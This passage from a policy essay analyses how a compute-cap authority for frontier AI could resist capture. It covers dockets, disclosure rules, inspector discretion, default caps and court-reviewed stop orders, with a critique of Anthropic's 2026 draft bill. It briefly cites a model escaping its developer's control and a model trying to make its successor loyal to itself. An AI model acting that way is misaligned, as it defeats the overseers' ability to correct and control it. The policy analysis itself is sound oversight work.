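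Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Commenters of every kind cited their own work, and 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations. The 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies and trade associations.

This is good evidence that businesses don't dominate the citations in AI dockets, but it isn't a strong test of Wagner's argument. The researchers excluded spreadsheets and appended reports, which is where a developer would put most of a 4,000-page filing. A company can also report its own unpublished experiments without citing anything. Businesses may cite little because they expect officials to value their first-hand knowledge. Tran and colleagues mention a survey in which former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they valued comments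 containing data and technical recommendations. In a dispute over *a*, developers would have most of the data.

The study also couldn't show whether comments changed any rules, since many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Even when one does, the docket can mislead readers about how much influence the comments had. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies seem to discuss many comments mainly to protect themselves in court.

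### Meetings before the proposal

An agency may have settled most of the questions by the time it publishes a proposal. For *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied the dockets of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before the EPA proposed these rules, industry had on average more than a hundred times as many recorded contacts with it as public interest groups did.

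The EPA needed facts about factories that their owners had, so its contact with them isn't proof of influence. But an official who has spent a year discussing a draft with one side will probably find that side's assumptions more natural. She also has a practical reason to resist later changes, because a large one may require another round of comments.

The authority's docket should open when work on the estimate begins. The Federal Communications Commission offers a model for recording meetings. In most of its rulemakings, anyone who lobbies its staff has to file a summary of what they said, usually within two business days. The commission tightened the rules in 2011, partly because many summaries had been too vague to be useful. A compute authority could require each entry to include any figure proposed for *a*, and could apply the rule to calls from the White House as well as from developers.

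Logging every conversation would be impractical for inspectors and embedded evaluators, who might talk to a developer's staff fifty times a day. They could keep notes in the authority's internal records and log publicly only conversations about what the estimate or the cap should be. Some lobbying would still be missing from the docket. If a developer persuades a senator, who then calls the authority's director, the docket will show only the senator's call.

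A log can show that only developers are talking to the authority, but it doesn't provide anyone to argue against them. Many American states pay a consumer advocate to oppose electricity companies' requests to raise prices. A compute advocate could similarly make the best honest case that efficiency is growing faster than developers claim. In Krishna and Morgan's model, she would be an expert with the opposite bias, even after every developer had come to want a looser cap.

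Five specialists at the authority's assumed salary of $1 million each would cost $5 million a year, or about 3% of its $150 million budget. The advocate would need the right to sue and the same access to confidential data as the authority. She would also need separate funding and a fixed term, because otherwise the authority could cut her budget after an embarrassing case. Her figures would deserve some suspicion too, since her job would be to argue for one side.

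### What the authority can publish

Publishing every developer's experiment records in the docket would show readers how to make AI progress faster, but publishing nothing would leave outsiders unable to challenge the estimate. Most of the inputs could be handled with something between full publication and secrecy, as the table suggests.

| Input | Who could see it, and when |
|---|---|
| The target E, the definition of efficiency, the final estimate of *a* and the reasons | Everyone, at once |
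| Each developer's largest training run in FLOP | Everyone, after a delay of perhaps a year |
| Each developer's own estimate of efficiency growth | Everyone, as a range or average across developers |
| Test questions | Authority staff and cleared experts until the authority retires the test, then everyone |
| Training methods, experiment records and scores of unreleased models | Authority staff, the advocate and cleared outside experts |
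| Weaknesses in a developer's security | Authority staff and cleared experts, with a public summary once the developer has fixed them |

With so few developers, even an average tells each one something about its rivals. Suppose three developers report growth of 3, 6 and 6, and the authority publishes the average of 5. The developer that reported 3 can work out that its rivals averaged 6 and must know something it doesn't. It won't learn their methods, but it will know they are worth looking for. A range such as "between 3 and 8" would reveal less to both rivals and the public.

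In American trade cases, when one company accuses another of selling imports too cheaply, its lawyers can read the other side's confidential cost data under a protective order, but they can't show the data to their client. A compute authority could similarly let cleared experts read everything and publish their opinion of the estimate, including any dissent. If three of five experts think *a* is 6 and two think it is 12, the public would learn, without seeing any training method, that the cap may be twice as high as it should be. However, the experts would need rules about later employment as strict as those for the authority's staff.

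Who decides what to hide matters as much as which categories of information may be hidden. Anthropic controlled the redactions in METR's study. For the safety research it wants companies to publish, AI Futures Project instead suggests requiring researchers to ask an outside auditor with access to the full records if they want to hide more than a few pre-approved exceptions. The authority could similarly let developers request secrecy but decide the requests itself.

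AI Futures Project admits that a duty to publish may lead companies to keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. Similarly, a developer might run its official efficiency tests for a compute authority on an older method. Showing sensitive results only to cleared experts would reduce the incentive to do this.

An agency can also stop publishing, as CAISSI has with its reports on AI systems. To prevent this, the law could block any increase in the cap until the authority has published its reasons. Developers who wanted a higher cap would then press the authority to explain itself.

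### How much to leave to judgement

The more discretion an official has, the more others can gain by influencing her. AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk rather than compute, but it accepts that compute limits are harder to manipulate. One of its example risk limits requires that a company's work carry less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Under that rule, a company could continue if an assessor estimated 0.9% but would have to stop if she estimated 1.1%, and nobody could prove that either estimate was biased. Whether a company used more than its permitted FLOP is a question of fact rather than judgment.

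AI Futures Project argues that a compute-based slowdown would apply to all frontier companies equally, so the government couldn't use it to punish one it disliked. This is true of a single ceiling but not of individual allowances, which an official could set higher for companies she favored.

This argument covers only half of the formula g = E/a. FLOP are easy to count, but *a* depends on tests, checkpoints and forecasts, so it would be nearly as open to argument as a risk estimate. A law could limit the damage by fixing a method for calculating *a* and letting the director depart from the result by at most 20%. If the method gave 6, she could choose anything from 4.8 to 7.2, and the allowance would be between 1.25 and about 0.83. Even within that limit, a director who chose 4.8 three years in a row would nearly double the cap, since 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95. The law could also require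 her departures to balance out over several years.

Removing discretion altogether can make inspections less effective, as an experiment in Gujarat showed. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator, which also took part in the auditor experiment. They doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories and required the regulator to assign the additional visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

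When inspectors could choose which factories to visit, they concentrated on those they expected to pollute most. The researchers estimated that the dirtiest-looking plants might get ten visits a year, while half of all plants would get less than one. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The inspectors had poor information, so better monitoring would have helped them further.

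An authority can have strict rules for the cap and still let its inspectors follow their suspicions, because the finding concerns where to look and the argument for compute limits concerns what to allow. If the authority can make 40 inspections a year at five developers, random assignment would mean about eight visits each, even if one developer's electricity use had doubled without explanation. Letting inspectors choose 30 of the visits and assigning the other ten at random would make more sense. If inspectors kept finding violations on random visits to a developer they rarely chose, someone should ask why they hadn't chosen it more often.

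A growth cap can't address every danger. As AI Futures Project points out, if a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, slower growth helps less than withdrawing that model. The authority or another agency would therefore need the power to stop a particular system, and that decision can't follow from a formula.

### When the data are missing

No matter how good its access is, the authority will sometimes have to set a cap without all the data it asked for, and the law has to specify what happens then. The table shows three possible defaults for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP with E at 6.

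| Default when data are missing | Next year's cap (FLOP) | Developers that gain by withholding data |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficiency triples | 2 × 10²⁶ | Those whose data would show more than threefold growth |
| Keep the cap where it is | 10²⁶ | Those whose data would show more than sixfold growth |
| Assume sixteenfold growth | 3.75 × 10²⁵ | Those whose data would show more than sixteenfold growth |

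Keeping the cap unchanged amounts to assuming sixfold growth, so it isn't a neutral choice. If growth is actually sixteenfold, developers would rather stay silent and keep a cap that should fall. Likewise, if a lawsuit froze the old cap until the case ended, developers would sue over every reduction, so reductions should take effect while the case continues.

Chemical regulation has used both kinds of default. Until 2016, an American company could usually start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency acted. It didn't have to run safety tests first, so a lack of data favoured the manufacturer. The European Union's chemicals law generally forbids a company to sell a substance until it has registered the required data.

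A tight default can be too harsh to use. An authority that threatened to cut the cap by more than 60% over one missing file would probably not carry out the threat, and developers would know this. The American programme for trading sulphur dioxide allowances is gentler. If a power station's emissions monitor fails, the operator has to fill the gap with substitute figures, which become more unfavourable as the monitor's record gets worse. A short failure makes little difference, but a station that often lacks data may have to report the most it could have emitted. A compute authority could similarly raise its assumed *a* in steps, starting close to last year's figure.

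Under a shared cap, developer B, whose largest run took only 10²⁵ FLOP, could withhold its data to tighten the ceiling on developer A. The penalty for missing data should therefore be a lower ceiling for only the developer that withheld them. Because this gives up some of the protection of equal treatment, the law should state the size of the penalty in advance. The authority also shouldn't be able to apply a tight default because of its own delays, since it could then lower the cap by leaving submissions unprocessed.

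### Stop orders that lapse

Procedural requirements can also keep a regulator from acting. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later a federal court threw out most of the ban, mainly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to protect the public. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and the EPA didn't ban the last type of asbestos still imported into the country until 2024.

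A draft federal AI bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 has a similar hurdle. The text that leaked in October is visibly unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it is 37 pages long, has an empty findings section, and never names Anthropic. But CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represented proposals the company had already published. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices.

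Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be stopped, and only a federal court in Washington could order it. According to CNA, the department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, adds that the department would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would lapse after 45 days, and the department would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

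Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide each question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. She would also have to consider how stopping the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require her to consider the harm of letting the model continue.

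A growth cap would be very unlikely to last under these terms. The authority would need eight successive orders to keep a cap in place for 360 days. If it had a 90% chance of winning each case, and the cases were independent, it would have only a 43% chance of winning all eight. The real odds would be better, because the same judge would see much of the same evidence each time. But a developer might need only one gap between orders to start a large run. The authority would also have to return to court before it could finish an investigation as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

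In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reproduces most of a statement in which Cimino defended the draft. Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses it. He pointed out that a court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, before any release. The blogger replies that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

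Anthropic has reason to fear an official with too much discretion. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary sent it a letter that barred foreign nationals from using two of its models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The evidence was a report of a narrow way around one model's safeguards. The government didn't make that evidence public, and there was no docket where anyone could test its reasons. Anthropic responded by blocking everyone's access, and CNA says the suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

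Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks it might make sense to weaken emergency powers if you don't trust the president to use them responsibly. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Bullock, who also calls Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable", though not as good as the rival FRONTIER Act. But according to Cimino, the draft would not change export controls, which the government used in June. The draft would therefore put heavy requirements on the one procedure designed for dangerous models while leaving officials free to send another export control letter, which an official who wanted quick results would probably do.

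Hashim reports that under the draft, Commerce could also never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that evaluators could certify themselves. Developers could pay the evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors. A compute authority under a similar law would need an act of Congress to replace a test on which every new model scored 97%.

The AI Kill Switch Act takes nearly the opposite approach. The Homeland Security Department could itself order companies to take emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This would be much faster, but without prompt court review it could also make a repeat of June easier.

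A compute authority's yearly cap could stay in force unless a court found it arbitrary. In an emergency, the authority could stop a single training run at once, but would have to publish its reasons within a few days and defend them before a judge within a few weeks. If the judge upheld the order, it would stay in force until the developer showed that the danger had passed. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general go to court as well, so that a single reluctant official can't prevent action. That would help against capture, though developers could then face court action from more officials.

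Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Cimino promised changes mainly to the parts that override state law, but also said the company would explore how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry. On 30 November Amodei published new proposals, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises. Under these proposals, the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, and states could adopt stricter rules than the federal ones.

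Such a threshold should be much easier to enforce than a requirement to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. But someone would still have to measure the capabilities and decide which safeguards match them. If the law left those definitions open, developers could fight over them every year, just as they would over *a*.
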